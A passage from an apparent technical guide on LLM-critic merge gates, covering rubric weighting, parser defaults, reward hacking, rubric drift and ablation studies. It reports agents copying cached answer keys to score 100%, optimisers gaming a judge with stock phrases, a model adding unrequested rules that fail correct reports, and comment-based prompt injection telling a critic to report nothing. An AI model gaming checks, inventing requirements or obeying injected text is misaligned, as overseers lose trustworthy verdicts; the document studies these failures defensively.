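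$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} A & \text{if } \min_{w \in W} w^\top x > 0, \\ B & \text{if } \max_{w \in W} w^\top x < 0, \\ \text{undetermined} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An answer therefore wins only if every permitted weighting favours it.

In the example about getting to campus, answer A passed the first two criteria and answer B passed the other two, so *x* = (1, 1, −1, −1). One weighting put A ahead by 0.70 to 0.30, and the reverse weighting put B ahead by the same margin. If the team permits both weightings, A's lead can be anywhere from −0.40 to +0.40, so the rule returns "undetermined".

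The team can settle the case by narrowing *W*. If it decides that the first two criteria together should get at least 60% of the weight, A's lead is at least 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, and A wins. The verdict then depends on a priority that people chose and wrote down. Pan and colleagues call this an *explicit completion* of the rubric.

The rule lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another, so it can't express a requirement such as "an answer that leaks a password always loses". Pan and colleagues note that vetoes need separate rules. A gate should therefore check for blocking findings before it weighs the criteria.

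### What an added trade-off rule costs

Pan and colleagues tested added trade-off rules on HUMAINE, a collection of human comparisons between chatbots. People chose the better chatbot on each of four criteria (task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction, and trust and safety) and overall. The researchers applied fixed rules to the four criterion scores in 30,425 comparisons, without an LLM judge, and checked the results against the overall choices.

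Under the strictest rule, a chatbot won only if it was better on some criteria and worse on none. Under a second rule, each criterion could have between 20% and 40% of the weight. This also settled cases where three criteria favored one chatbot and the fourth favored the other, because the three together always had at least 60%. Under a third rule, the trust and safety criterion could have up to 55% of the weight, so the verdict was undetermined when that criterion alone opposed the other three.

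| Rule | Comparisons decided | Disagreements with people's clear overall choices |
|---|---|---|
| No conflicting criteria | 78.0% | 196 of 22,437 (0.87%) |
| Each criterion has 20–40% of the weight | 80.5% | 224 of 23,160 (0.97%) |
| Trust and safety can have up to 55% | 79.7% | 210 of 22,935 (0.92%) |

The second rule decided 756 more comparisons than the first, a gain of 2.5 percentage points. These added decisions were much less reliable than the first rule's. In the 723 cases where the person had a clear preference, 28 decisions (3.9%) went against it. The overall disagreement rate barely rose despite these errors, so a team that adds a trade-off rule should measure errors on the newly decided cases separately.

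Subtracting figures in the table shows that the second rule's verdict differed from people's more often when trust and safety alone pointed the other way (14 of 225 cases, 6.2%) than when another criterion did (14 of 498, 2.8%). The counts are small, but they give some support for leaving the safety conflicts to a person.

If people can't state their weights as numbers, a team can infer a permitted range from their choices on a few conflicting cases. Pan and colleagues tried this with the people who rated chatbot responses for MultiPref, using up to four of each rater's earlier choices. The inferred weights decided 110 more pairs but contradicted the rater in 16 of the 106 with a clear preference, an error rate of 15.1% compared with 0.7% for the strict rule. A handful of examples was therefore a poor basis for the extra verdicts.

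### Exact rules applied to someone else's scores

Code can apply a rule correctly and still return a verdict that the intended person would reject. Pan and colleagues replaced each MultiPref rater's own criterion scores with the average of the other three raters' scores, keeping the rule and the preferences the same. The number of verdicts that contradicted the rater's overall preference rose from 16 to 780 out of 2,707. Using a single other rater's scores raised the error rate by about as much, so averaging did not cause the increase.

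People may adjust their criterion scores to fit the response they already prefer, which would make their own scores unusually good predictors and explain part of this gap. The result still matters for a gate, because a critic's scores are never the team's own. If the team wants verdicts that match its lead maintainer's standards, it should compare the critic's answers with that maintainer's on each criterion.

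Adjusting the formula may not help much. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the judgements on each criterion fixed, tried different ways of weighting and grouping them, and found no consistent improvement.

### Weighted scores and thresholds

Many systems instead compute a weighted sum of the criterion scores and compare it with a threshold. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) notes that rubric-based judges typically weight all criteria equally, so an uncertain judgement counts as much as a confident one. A weighted sum also lets a high score for style offset a serious fault.

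LiteLLM's *LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a judge in a commercial gateway between applications and language models. The judge can block a reply that scores below a threshold. The sample configuration sets the threshold at 80 out of 100, with 60% of the weight on whether the reply is "helpful and correct" and 40% on whether it is professional and polite. Two invented replies to a customer asking about a refund show the problem.

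| Reply | Helpful and correct | Tone | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite, but gives the wrong deadline | 68 | 100 | 80.8 | Pass |
| Correct, but curt | 95 | 55 | 79.0 | Block |

A reply with a perfect tone score needs only about 67 points for helpfulness and correctness to avoid being blocked. The judge also marks each criterion as passed or failed, but the decision to block depends only on the total.

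Changing the weights can't fully solve this. With a threshold of 80, a complete failure on one criterion is certain to block an output only if that criterion has more than 20% of the weight. The weights add up to 100%, so at most four criteria can have that much. If a team wanted each of ten serious faults to block an output, it would have to raise the threshold above 90, and minor weaknesses would then block good outputs. It is simpler to let any confirmed serious fault block an output by itself and use the weighted total only to rank the outputs that remain.

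### When the parser invents an answer

The gate's code can also produce a wrong verdict. In an early prototype that Wahi describes, a model rewrote a code-quality judge's instructions to bring its scores closer to people's. One edit replaced the whole scoring rubric with a placeholder. Without criteria, the judge returned prose instead of the expected score fields. The program that read its answers caught the resulting errors and silently entered 3 out of 5 for every quality.

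The average error improved from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system promoted the emptied prompt as the best version. An invented example shows how this can happen. If people score four pieces of code 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a lenient judge scores them 4, 4, 4 and 5, the judge is off by 1.25 points on average. A judge that always gives 3 is off by only 0.5, although it can't tell good code from bad.

A person found the problem during an audit. PROCTOR now tests whether an edited prompt still parses and keeps its declared output format before the edit can take effect. Wahi's list of 13 events from the automatic checks includes this incident, even though the original check promoted the prompt, so the list slightly overstates what those checks caught.

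The opposite error also occurred. After one edit, an agent's instructions called for a list of findings instead of a single JSON object. The agent returned a list with correct classifications, but the scoring program crashed on it. Depending on how the program handled the crash, either the whole run stopped or the good edit got a score of zero.

Hasan and Lwowski (*Same Outputs, Different Scores*, 2026) measured how much such defaults matter in published benchmarks. They ran five models that interpret images and applied different scoring rules to the same stored answers. One question in MMAD, an industrial inspection benchmark, was whether a part was defective, and one model's answer was "The object is a nail." The official scorer matched this answer to the option with the closest spelling, "Yes", and marked it correct.

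That default gave Llama-3.2-11B an accuracy of 74.1%, compared with 52.2% when the scorer counted unreadable answers as wrong. The rule made no difference for the three models that always answered with a clear option letter. A team that tests its parser only on a critic that answers clearly may therefore miss the problem until it switches models.

Counting unreadable answers as wrong can also distort the score. Hasan and Lwowski examined 110 MMAD replies that gave no clear answer letter. The models had committed to an option in only 23% of them, yet the official scorer marked 72% correct. The stricter rule of counting them all as wrong, however, missed the 17% that stated the right answer in words. The safest approach for a gate is to record unreadable answers as unreadable and report how often they occur.

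A parser can also pick the wrong part of a readable answer. Eleven of MMAD's thirteen scoring scripts used the last option letter in a reply and two used the first, which changed one reasoning model's accuracy by 9.5 points. Similarly, if a critic writes "I considered a block, but this should pass", a program that searches for the first verdict word would record a block. The verdict and findings need their own fields, and the parser should ignore everything else.

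### When the critic does not answer

Unusable answers can be very rare, but the rate depends on the setup. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) had a rule to label them "unknown" and count them as failures, but none occurred in 72,620 judgements. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026), most judges rarely failed to produce readable output, but some combinations of model, language and prompt failed much more often. A team should measure this rate on its own outputs, and again after changing the model or the prompt.

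Retrying is a sensible first response if the rule for retries doesn't depend on the verdict. Xu allowed one retry after a connection or server error, but none after an unreadable answer or an unwelcome verdict. Of 1,140 requests, 21 needed a retry and all 21 succeeded, while two others produced no usable verdict. If a system retried whenever the critic blocked an output, faulty outputs would get extra chances to pass.

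If no verdict arrives, the gate has to let the output through or hold it. LiteLLM returns the reply to the user when the judge fails or its verdict is unreadable, and logs a warning. Let π be the share of unreviewed outputs with a fault that the gate should have blocked, *H* the harm such a fault does, and *B* the cost of holding a good output. Letting outputs through costs less on average if

$$\pi H < (1-\pi)B.$$

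In the earlier invented example, a merged fault wastes 20 hours and a false block wastes 2. If 5% of outputs have faults, letting an output through wastes 1 hour on average and holding it wastes 1.9. If a merged fault wastes 200 hours instead, letting an output through wastes 10 hours on average. So a team might let documentation changes through during an outage but hold changes to payment code.

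Outputs that the critic fails to review may be faulty more often than those it reviews. A very large change is more likely to exceed the model's input limit or make the review time out, and it has more room for faults. If the gate passes whatever the critic can't finish, someone could avoid review by making a change too big for the critic to read. The gate should therefore send a change to a person when the change itself caused the failure, even if it lets changes through when the model provider is down. Any changes the gate holds will pile up during a long outage, so the team also needs a human override, such as Cloudflare's "break glass" comment, for urgent fixes.

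## Keeping the gate sound when outputs and rules are optimised

A critic's error rates hold for outputs like those in its test set. When someone uses the critic to choose among outputs, or to train the model that writes them, the outputs shift towards whatever the critic scores highly. Even a critic that is rarely wrong on ordinary work can then make many mistakes.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score for an output *y* as a sum of three parts:

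$$J(y) = q(y) + b(y) + \varepsilon,$$

where *q* is the output's true quality, *b* the judge's bias and ε random variation. Averaging several runs reduces ε but leaves *b* as it was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a critic adds two points whenever the description of a code change mentions "robust error handling". If 3% of changes mention it, the bias affects few verdicts. Now suppose an agent writes ten versions of each change and submits the one with the highest score. Properly rewriting the upload code gains one point and the phrase gains two, so a version with the phrase beats a version with better code. Before long, nearly every change contains the phrase. Researchers speak of *reward hacking* when optimisation raises the score while true quality stays the same or falls.

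### When the critic supplies the reward

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that earn higher rewards. If an LLM judge with a rubric sets the reward, training also reinforces answers that exploit the judge's weaknesses. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes trained answers that earned credit by claiming to be correct. The researchers regraded them with a prompt that told the judge not to accept such claims alone and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as satisfied. The mean score fell from 0.83 to 0.42, even before the quotations were checked. Because the prompt changed two things at once, the result doesn't show how much the demand for quotations contributed.

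A more accurate judge does not make up for a rubric that leaves something out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), trained models satisfied the listed criteria while their answers got worse on qualities the rubric did not mention, such as precision, relevance and conciseness. When judges compared answers without the rubric, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons against the model it started from, even in the best run with a strong judge. *CARE* (2026) recommends rewriting a criterion if it has a loophole and adding one if the rubric does not cover the fault.

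A team can watch for reward hacking during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) graded the model's answers every 20 steps, once with the training judge and once with a stronger judge from another model family. The researchers treated one judge's scores rising while the other's fell as the sign of hacking, because a fixed bias in either judge shifts its scores by a constant and cannot cause that divergence. This check would miss a weakness that both judges share, and Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges from different companies often repeat each other's confident errors. People should therefore grade a sample too. To make hacking harder, *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random subset of criteria at each step, while *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing the rubric before training.

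### Field cases from prompt optimisation

Optimisation can exploit a judge without any training. In one of Wahi's loops, the judge compared an agent's explanations with a human reviewer's and gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms. Nobody had told the optimiser, the model that rewrites prompts, about this preference, but it changed the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed passage full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at identifying defects.

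The same thing can happen when a team tunes a judge. Wahi tuned a code-quality judge's prompt on 15 directories until its scores exactly matched the human ones in 80% of cases. With the same prompt, the judge's scores matched the labels on 51.9% of all 54 directories. If the 54 include the original 15 and those results held, the judge matched only about 41% of the other 39. Overfitting is the obvious explanation, but the model-written labels on those 39 may also have contributed.

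A wrong label can do more damage in an optimisation loop than in a single test. In the case of the missing tax clauses, the wrong label made the agent's correct finding count as an error, and the optimiser responded by deleting the tax rules from the agent's prompt. In a test, the label would have lowered the score by one point, but here the agent lost a check it needed for every later contract. A team should therefore read the cases behind any edit that deletes a rule.

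### An unpassable test case

In early runs, some agents could read files, and their workspaces contained cached results from earlier evaluations. Some of them copied the expected answers they found there. On a suite of 47 contract cases, the reported score was 100%. After Wahi removed the file tools and cached results, it fell to 68.1% (32 cases). Across six suites, the compromised runs all scored 100%, while the clean scores ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%.

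A mistake in the test suite exposed the copying. The case that treats an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation was among the 47, so a sound agent could pass at most 46. An agent that passed all 47 must have obtained the answer some other way. Wahi now plants such cases on purpose and calls them *canaries*. A perfect score triggers an audit before anyone trusts the result.

A canary can reveal copying even if nobody knows how the agent got the answers. It won't work if the agent copies selectively and deliberately fails the canary, though Wahi has not observed this. A canary could also cause harm if the optimiser sees it. PROCTOR passes failing training cases to a model for diagnosis, and a canary among them could produce a spurious rule, such as one against full stops. Canaries therefore belong among the cases that the optimiser never receives. A team can test a critic the same way by adding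 a clean output to the test set and an invented fault for it to the answer key. A critic that reports exactly that fault has probably seen the key.

### The defences and their record

PROCTOR now runs the agents under test without file tools. The models that diagnose failures, draft edits and grade them have no tools either, and none of them can apply an edit. Each starts every round with no memory of the last, but within a round the optimiser retains the grading model's objections while it revises an edit. Wahi concedes that an edit accepted on the third attempt may be better, or may only suit that grader better.

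Other rules target memorisation. Any example an edit adds has to be anonymous, newly written and built around a general principle. The grading model rejects edits that copy about ten or more consecutive words from a training case. It also has to check where a specific number came from. A limit on contract length is acceptable if it comes from a professional standard, but not if the optimiser inferred it from three cases that happened to fail. The two limits could have identical wording, so a mechanical check can't distinguish them.

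In suites of at least 20 cases, PROCTOR also holds some cases back. The models never see these cases, and the system records only their overall pass rate. It issues a warning if the training pass rate rises and the held-out rate does not. In the largest suite, one optimisation run raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. Wahi considers this good evidence that the improvement generalises, but the held-out gain amounts to two cases, which is not far above the usual variation between reruns.

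The 13 rejections and reversals that PROCTOR logged in about fifty rounds fall into five groups.

| Event | Count |
|---|---|
| An edit lowered the pass rate, and the system reversed it | 6 |
| An edit told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| An edit added too many examples | 2 |
| An edit replaced the rubric with a placeholder | 1 |
| An agent passed the unpassable case | 1 |

Wahi describes each event as a corrupted or regressed promotion that did not happen. The placeholder doesn't fit that description because it did win promotion, and three other events may not fit it either. The two edits with too many examples may have been good, and the canary exposed a compromised test, not a bad edit.

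Without a similar run that omits the checks, the count of rejected edits doesn't show how many would have done lasting harm, or whether measuring the pass rate after each edit would have been enough. Wahi leaves the comparison with a control optimiser to a companion paper. The count also excludes harmful edits that passed every check. In the run on the largest suite, the checks rejected nothing, but a low count can mean either that the edits were good or that the checks missed the bad ones.

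### Responses written to exploit a rubric

Wahi's optimiser found the judge's weakness by trial and error. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily a model can exploit a rubric deliberately. For each criterion, an attacking model wrote 500 responses meant to score highly while violating the criterion's purpose. A judge scored them from 0 to 10. A third model, which did not see the scores, decided whether the responses that scored 7 or more were exploits. The *verified fool rate* is the share of all attempts that scored 7 or more and that the third model labelled as exploits.

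Under one criterion, a response should derive its claims from reported evidence or established mechanisms. An exploit can include citations and technical vocabulary without real support. The verified fool rate was 46.4% across the rubrics that the researchers' system had derived from human preferences.

They then had a model repair the criteria with a fixed set of edits, such as stating what should earn no credit or capping the score when something is missing. An edit had to reduce successful exploits without making the judge's scores less reliable on development data. The fool rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker succeeded, fell to 36.0%, and agreement between judges hardly changed (from 0.531 to 0.519, where 1 is perfect). When the researchers let reliability fall further, the fool rate was still 29.9%.

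The absolute rates are uncertain because a model identified the exploits. In a check of 42 high-scoring responses, it labelled 22 as exploits, and a majority of three human annotators agreed on 16 of them. The fall from 46.4% to 36.0% is somewhat more reliable because the same model labelled the responses before and after the repair.

Precise criteria were often easier to exploit than vague ones, because they described what a good response should look like and the attacker could use that description. This is not a good reason to make criteria vaguer. One rubric had a fool rate of only 29.7%, but its criteria applied to an average of 3% of prompts on one dataset, so it also had few chances to detect anything. A better solution for a gate is to check the evidence outside the critic, for instance by looking up each citation. Roy and colleagues did not use their repaired rubrics in training,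 where the optimisation would continue for much longer.

### Instructions hidden in reviewed text

An author can sometimes influence a critic more directly by putting instructions into the output, which is a form of *prompt injection*. For example, the author might write in a comment in `export.py` that the security team has approved the file and that reviewers should report no problems. The critic reads that comment in the same prompt as its rubric and may follow it.

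A gate protects against only some of these instructions. If the hidden instruction is to block a change, the critic must still give a listed category and evidence that passes the gate's checks. But if the instruction is to report nothing, the gate has no findings to check, and the change passes. The critic's explanation is unlikely to reveal the cause, since the models that Gema and colleagues tested recorded a decision to follow a cue less often when the cue came through a tool.

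The safest measure is to remove such text before the critic reads it. For code, a program can strip the comments and run a second review on what remains. If the critic reports the password only when the comments are gone, a person should look at the comments. For documents, a program can remove text that human readers can't see, such as white letters on a white page. The rubric should come from a protected location, so that the change under review can't alter the rules used to judge it.

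Some instructions will still get through, because they can sit in variable names, error messages or ordinary sentences that the critic has to read. Marking the reviewed text as data may help, but the marking is only another written instruction. Taking away the critic's tools, as PROCTOR does with its grading model, limits what a successful instruction can do but doesn't make the verdict reliable. Wahi notes that PROCTOR's grader reads text "written to be persuasive to it". Checks that don't interpret language, such as a secret scanner, should therefore run regardless of the critic's verdict. A team can also plant the same faults with and without a hidden instruction and compare the critic's recall in the two cases.

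### How rubrics drift when models revise them

Loopholes give a team a reason to revise its rubric, and an easy way to do so is to ask a model to look for ambiguities and gaps. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when models do this repeatedly. In its main task, an agent inspects an invented cloud system and reports its security weaknesses. A judge then answers a list of yes/no checks, and the report passes only if every answer is yes. The test set had 36 correct reports and 72 flawed ones. Twelve of the flawed reports omitted a real weakness that the rubric writers had not anticipated.

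Claude Opus 5.5 revised a human-written rubric over four rounds, under a general instruction to improve it. The share of correct reports that passed fell from 97.2% to 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another. The model had added requirements that were not part of the task, especially that a report recommend a remedy.

Opus had written the second starting rubric and then corrected it after seeing 36 reports labelled pass or fail. The rubric included an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness. Opus removed this question from nearly every environment, calling it "the vague completeness check" in one note. The rubric then caught 25.0% and 8.3% of the unanticipated omissions in the two runs, down from 100%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept the question but turned it into a closed list, which had much the same effect.

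Restricting the model to deleting or merging checks prevented the drift on this task. But under the same restriction on SummEdits, a set of human-labelled conversation summaries, merging produced longer checks and the share of correct summaries that passed fell from 78.4% to 70.6%.

A model cannot reliably detect this drift by writing its own tests. In one experiment, the model wrote 72 test reports and the intended verdict for each. The judge agreed with at least 71 of those verdicts in every round, but 94% of the correct reports in the main test set still failed the rubric. The model had written its "good" reports to the same mistaken standard. One revision based on the 36 labelled reports raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 80.6–83.3%.

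### A gate for changes to the rubric

Asgari and colleagues propose gating these revisions as a team would gate code changes. Their gates determine only whether a change to the rubric takes effect, while the judge and the rubric still determine whether a report passes.

One of the gates needs to know what each check contributes. If a report fails the set of checks $F_i$, each check in the set receives a share of

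$$\frac{1}{|F_i|}.$$

This is the check's *Shapley value*, a measure from game theory for dividing a result among its contributors. Shares from flawed reports count as credit, and shares from correct reports count as blame. In one environment, three checks in the revised rubric each failed all three correct reports, so each had blame of 3 × 1/3 = 1. A check has a *unique catch* if it is the only one that fails a flawed report. Of 186 checks that the models deleted, 78 had a unique catch and only 2 had any blame.

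| Gate | What it tests | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| R (regression) | Whether the whole revision makes results worse on labelled reports | It accepted a revision that reduced correct reports passed from 95.8% to 70.8% in environments without labels |
| P (provenance) | Whether a change alters a check that came from people or labels; whether a new check fails more than half of all reports | It let in harmful checks that failed fewer reports |
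| S (Shapley) | Whether a deletion loses a unique catch; whether an addition or rewrite fails correct reports | It allowed the deletion of the open question about other weaknesses |
| S+P | Both sets of rules | It mistook one rewritten check for a new one and let it in |

Gate S failed because each environment had only one example of an unanticipated omission. The researchers withheld each report's own label when scoring it, so that the label could not decide the verdict, but this left the gate with no evidence that the question was useful. They recommend at least two labelled examples of each rare flaw. Gate S can also allow two checks that catch the same flaw to both be deleted, because neither is the only one that catches it.

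The combined gate kept 9 of 10 revision sequences within 5 points of their starting quality. The researchers then replayed one sequence from each starting rubric with three judge models.

| Measure | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hand-written rubric: correct reports passed** | | | |
| At the start | 100.0% | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| After four rounds without a gate | 5.6% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
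| With gate S+P | 97.2% | 94.4% | 91.7% |
| **Label-taught rubric: unanticipated omissions caught** | | | |
| At the start | 91.7% | 100% | 100% |
| After four rounds without a gate | 16.7% | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| With gate S+P | 91.7% | 100% | 100% |

The collapse without a gate happened whichever of these three judges applied the rubric. But the judges and the models that revised the rubrics are all Claude models, so judges from other companies might differ more.

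Gate S+P sometimes caught fewer flawed outputs than revision without a gate on the two datasets with human labels, SummEdits and RAGTruth, which tests whether answers and summaries are faithful to their sources. On all six sequences that started from a label-taught rubric, the gate passed more correct outputs and caught at most 4.1 percentage points fewer flawed ones, a difference of two summaries out of 49. On a SummEdits sequence that started from a model-written rubric without label corrections, it caught about 6 points fewer.

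The combined gate mostly prevented damage and improved little on the starting rubrics. On RAGTruth, unrestricted revision reduced the share of faithful responses that passed from 71.4% to 48.2%, while the gate kept it at 71.4%. On SummEdits, the gate recovered only about half of the loss. The hand-written rubric caught none of the unanticipated omissions at the start, and it still caught none after gated revision in the replay with three judges. A team could have got similar results by not letting a model revise the rubric at all. The large improvements came from labelled outputs, so labelling outputs is a better place to start when a rubric needs work.

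## Testing whether the gate improves oversight

A gate improves oversight if it lets fewer faults through, stops fewer good outputs or saves people time, without doing too much worse on the other two. To test this, a team has to compare what happens to the same outputs with and without the gate.

### A comparison on the same outputs

The comparison needs at least five arrangements, or *arms*.

| Arm | What stops a change |
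|---|---|
| No critic | Only the team's existing tests and human review |
| Critic decides | The critic's own verdict |
| Evidence only | Any finding whose evidence passes its checks |
| Categories only | Any finding that the critic places in a listed category |
| Full gate | A finding in a listed category whose evidence passes its checks |

In the invoice example, the evidence-only arm would stop the change over the name `tmp2`, because the critic's quotation matches the file. The categories-only arm would stop a change over a vague complaint if the critic filed it under a listed category. Comparing the full gate with the categories-only arm shows the effect of the evidence requirement, and comparing it with the evidence-only arm shows the effect of the category restriction.

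A sixth arm could show whether it helps to apply the gate's rules in code rather than have a model apply them. The model would receive the findings, the check results and the written rules, and then decide.

If the team saves the critic's findings and verdict for each output, a program can work out what every arm would have done with them, so random variation between runs can't favour one arm. However, asking for evidence may change what the critic reports. To measure that effect, the team needs a second set of runs with a prompt that doesn't ask for evidence.

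Besides a quotation, the critic's proposed fix can serve as evidence. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* describes a filter that runs the original code and the fixed version on the same tests. If both pass and behave identically, the fix was unnecessary, and the filter changes the critic's rejection to an acceptance. A team could test this as a separate version of the evidence requirement.

People should decide which outputs are faulty before they see the critic's findings. In an opinion article for the Hindustan Times, Tallam describes an experiment in which crowdworkers did subjective labelling tasks with and without a model's suggestions. The suggestions didn't make them faster, but made them more confident and drew their answers towards the model's. The model then scored better when the researchers tested it against those answers. The article gives no figures, but the same bias could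 make a critic look more accurate than it is.

People who label faults without the critic's help will miss some that the critic finds. A second group should therefore assess the critic's findings afterwards, without knowing which ones the gate removed.

Records from normal use can't replace this test. DoorDash, the delivery company, points out that data on which review comments engineers accept can't show which bugs the reviewer missed, or when it was right to report nothing. Cloudflare's override rate can't show these things either.

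Replaying saved findings can't measure human time either. To measure it, the team has to randomly assign live work to different arms. It should assign whole teams or repositories, since a developer who has encountered the gate on one change may behave differently on the next. It should count the time people spend reading findings, disputing false blocks, reviewing changes that passed and repairing faults that escaped.

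### When fewer false blocks are worth more escapes

In the earlier base-rate example, a critic reviewed 1,000 outputs, 50 of them faulty, and raised 45 true alarms and 57 false ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a gate removes 38 of the false alarms and 5 of the true ones. That leaves 19 false alarms and 40 true ones, so precision rises from 44% to 68% and recall falls from 90% to 80%.

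The gate has prevented 38 false blocks and caused 5 extra escapes. If an escape costs *E* and a false block costs *B*, the gate is worth having when

$$38B > 5E, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{E}{B} < 7.6.$$

In the earlier examples, a false block wasted 2 hours and a merged fault wasted 20, a ratio of 10. At that ratio, the gate does more harm than good, because it saves 76 hours on false blocks but adds 100 hours of work on merged faults.

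The result changes if developers still see the findings that the gate removes. If they fix 70% of the real faults they see as advice, only 1.5 of the 5 extra faults escape on average. If each of the 43 advisory findings takes 10 minutes to read, reading them all takes about 7 hours. The table gives the hours lost per 1,000 outputs under these assumptions when a false block wastes 2 hours.

| Arrangement | An escape costs 10 hours | 20 hours | 200 hours |
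|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Critic decides | 164 | 214 | 1,114 |
| Gate, removed findings hidden | 138 | 238 | 2,038 |
| Gate, removed findings shown as advice | 110 | 175 | 1,345 |

When the findings are shown as advice, the gate does better than the critic as long as each escaped defect loses the team less than about 46 hours. Above that, the extra defects the critic catches save more time than its false blocks waste. A team might therefore gate most of its code this way but have a person decide on every finding in its payment code.

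The table assumes that developers act on every block. They probably wouldn't if the critic decided, because more than half of its blocks are false. If they overrode 5 of its 45 correct blocks, as many faults would escape as with the gate that hides the removed findings, and there would still be more false blocks than with that gate.

A break-even point from a sample this small is very uncertain. Given 5 losses among 45 true alarms, the gate's real loss rate could be from about 4% to 24%. Even if the number of false alarms removed were exact, the break-even ratio could be between 3.5 and 23. Ten times as many faulty outputs, with the same proportions, would narrow the range to about 6 to 10. Planting faults is probably the easiest way to get that many.

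### Studies that switch off one part

No published study appears to have compared the same critic with and without a gate on the same outputs while counting escapes, false blocks and human time. Asgari and colleagues compared revisions with and without a gate, but their gates acted on changes to a rubric. Several other studies switch off one part of a similar process.

*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a program applies decision rules better than a model. Its system checks the claims in a scientific paper against other literature, the paper's derivations and sometimes its code. A model judges whether the evidence on each claim is sufficient and which side it favours. A program then labels the claim supported, flawed, questioned or unverified.

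The researchers kept the claims, the evidence and the judgements of whether the evidence was sufficient the same, but gave a model the complete rules and let it assign the labels. Both arms required the same minimum amount of evidence for a "supported" label. The table compares the results with human labels on 300 papers.

| Who applied the rules | Problem claims labelled supported | Problem claims labelled flawed or questioned | Sound claims labelled supported |
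|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 12.4% | 71.3% | 80.9% |
| Program | 6.8% | 76.4% | 77.6% |

The program accepted about 171 fewer of the 3,050 claims with a problem, but it also withheld the label "supported" from about 133 more of the 4,033 sound claims.

Another of the paper's results suggests that the program applied the rules more accurately than the model, not just more strictly. The program normally labels a claim as supported only if at least two thirds of the checks that apply to it find sufficient support. When the researchers required only one such check, the program labelled 84.7% of sound claims and 10.4% of problem claims as supported, and both figures are better than the model's.

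Reasoning models made almost no mistakes when Pan and colleagues gave them a rule and a clean list of five entries. The records in *FactReview* are longer and less tidy, which may explain why the model did worse on them.

This experiment isolates the effect of who applies the rules. Every arm required evidence, so the experiment doesn't show what a gate adds overall. The direction of the errors also doesn't carry over to a merge gate. Stricter evidence requirements reduce escapes in *FactReview*, which requires evidence before it accepts a claim, but increase them in a merge gate, which requires evidence before it blocks a change.

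Moutesidis (2026), in *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, tested a two-part checking stage in an agent that looks for security flaws in websites. A second model, the verifier, examines each finding and its evidence. Fixed rules then determine what happens to the finding and can also lower its severity or mark it false. Moutesidis ran the agent 40 times on two deliberately vulnerable applications, with each part on or off.

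| Active parts | Precision of the report (median) | Real findings kept | False findings removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40.0% | 96.2% | 1.7% |
| Rules only | 31.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Verifier only | 44.4% | 98.9% | 17.5% |
| Both | 50.0% | 93.8% | 22.6% |

The precision figures come from one of the two applications, because nearly every finding on the other was real. The other columns combine both applications. The first row shows some removals because a few simple filters ran in every arm.

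The fixed rules never marked a finding false in the 40 runs. The verifier made all 29 of the checking stage's removals. Rules alone may not make a critic more precise, because a rule about what to do with false findings has no effect unless something identifies them. In the invoice gate, the quotation match and the test runs identify false findings.

However, Moutesidis tested different rules from those in the invoice gate. The study left in place a separate requirement that findings cite captured evidence, and it didn't test a list of blocking categories. It therefore separates the verifier's effect from that of one set of rules, but it provides little evidence about the two restrictions a merge gate depends on.

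The full stage also removed 5 of the 81 real findings. Keeping 76 was not enough to show with 95% confidence that it keeps at least 90%, the standard Moutesidis had set in advance. One of the five was a real account takeover. The system had masked the login details in the saved evidence, so the verifier couldn't find the passage it was supposed to quote. An evidence requirement can therefore cause an escape even when the critic has done everything right.

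Models from the same family as the agent decided which findings were real, and a human check had not been completed. The author was also testing his own system. He describes two early problems that are useful to know about when planning such a test. In a pilot, every run with the full system scored higher than every run without the verifier, but with only three runs per arm, chance alone would produce a separation that clean in one comparison out of ten. An early version of the scoring also showed the grader only a summary of each finding's evidence, so findings with their proof elsewhere counted as false. This briefly made the full system look like the worst arm.

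*MEvince* (2026) tests a system that identifies the attack techniques described in malware reports. The field is more distant, but the comparison is cleaner because it isolates the verification step, using the same model's answers before and after it. The step removed 25 false identifications and 3 correct ones, raising precision only from 36.6% to 38.4%. Because it removed about eight false answers for every correct one, it would be worthwhile if missing a technique does less than about eight times as much harm as reporting a wrong one. However, nothing in the system blocks an output.

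### Two large experiments in real use

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. The LLM critic commented on reviewers' drafts, not on the papers. It prompted reviewers to make vague criticisms specific, pointed out passages that might answer their questions and flagged unprofessional remarks. Before the review period, the researchers randomly assigned each paper to receive feedback on none, half or all of its reviews.

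Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote the feedback in several steps. The system posted it only if it passed four automatic tests, which checked that the feedback made constructive suggestions, addressed the reviewer, did more than restate the review and had the right format. If the feedback failed any test, the system generated a new version once and posted nothing if that failed too.

Of the 22,467 reviews selected for feedback, 18,946 received it. Another 2,692 didn't need any, and for 829 the feedback failed the tests. Among reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% updated their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This comparison leaves out the selected reviews that got no feedback. If we include them and assume that none was updated, the rate is still 22.4%, so the feedback led to more revisions.

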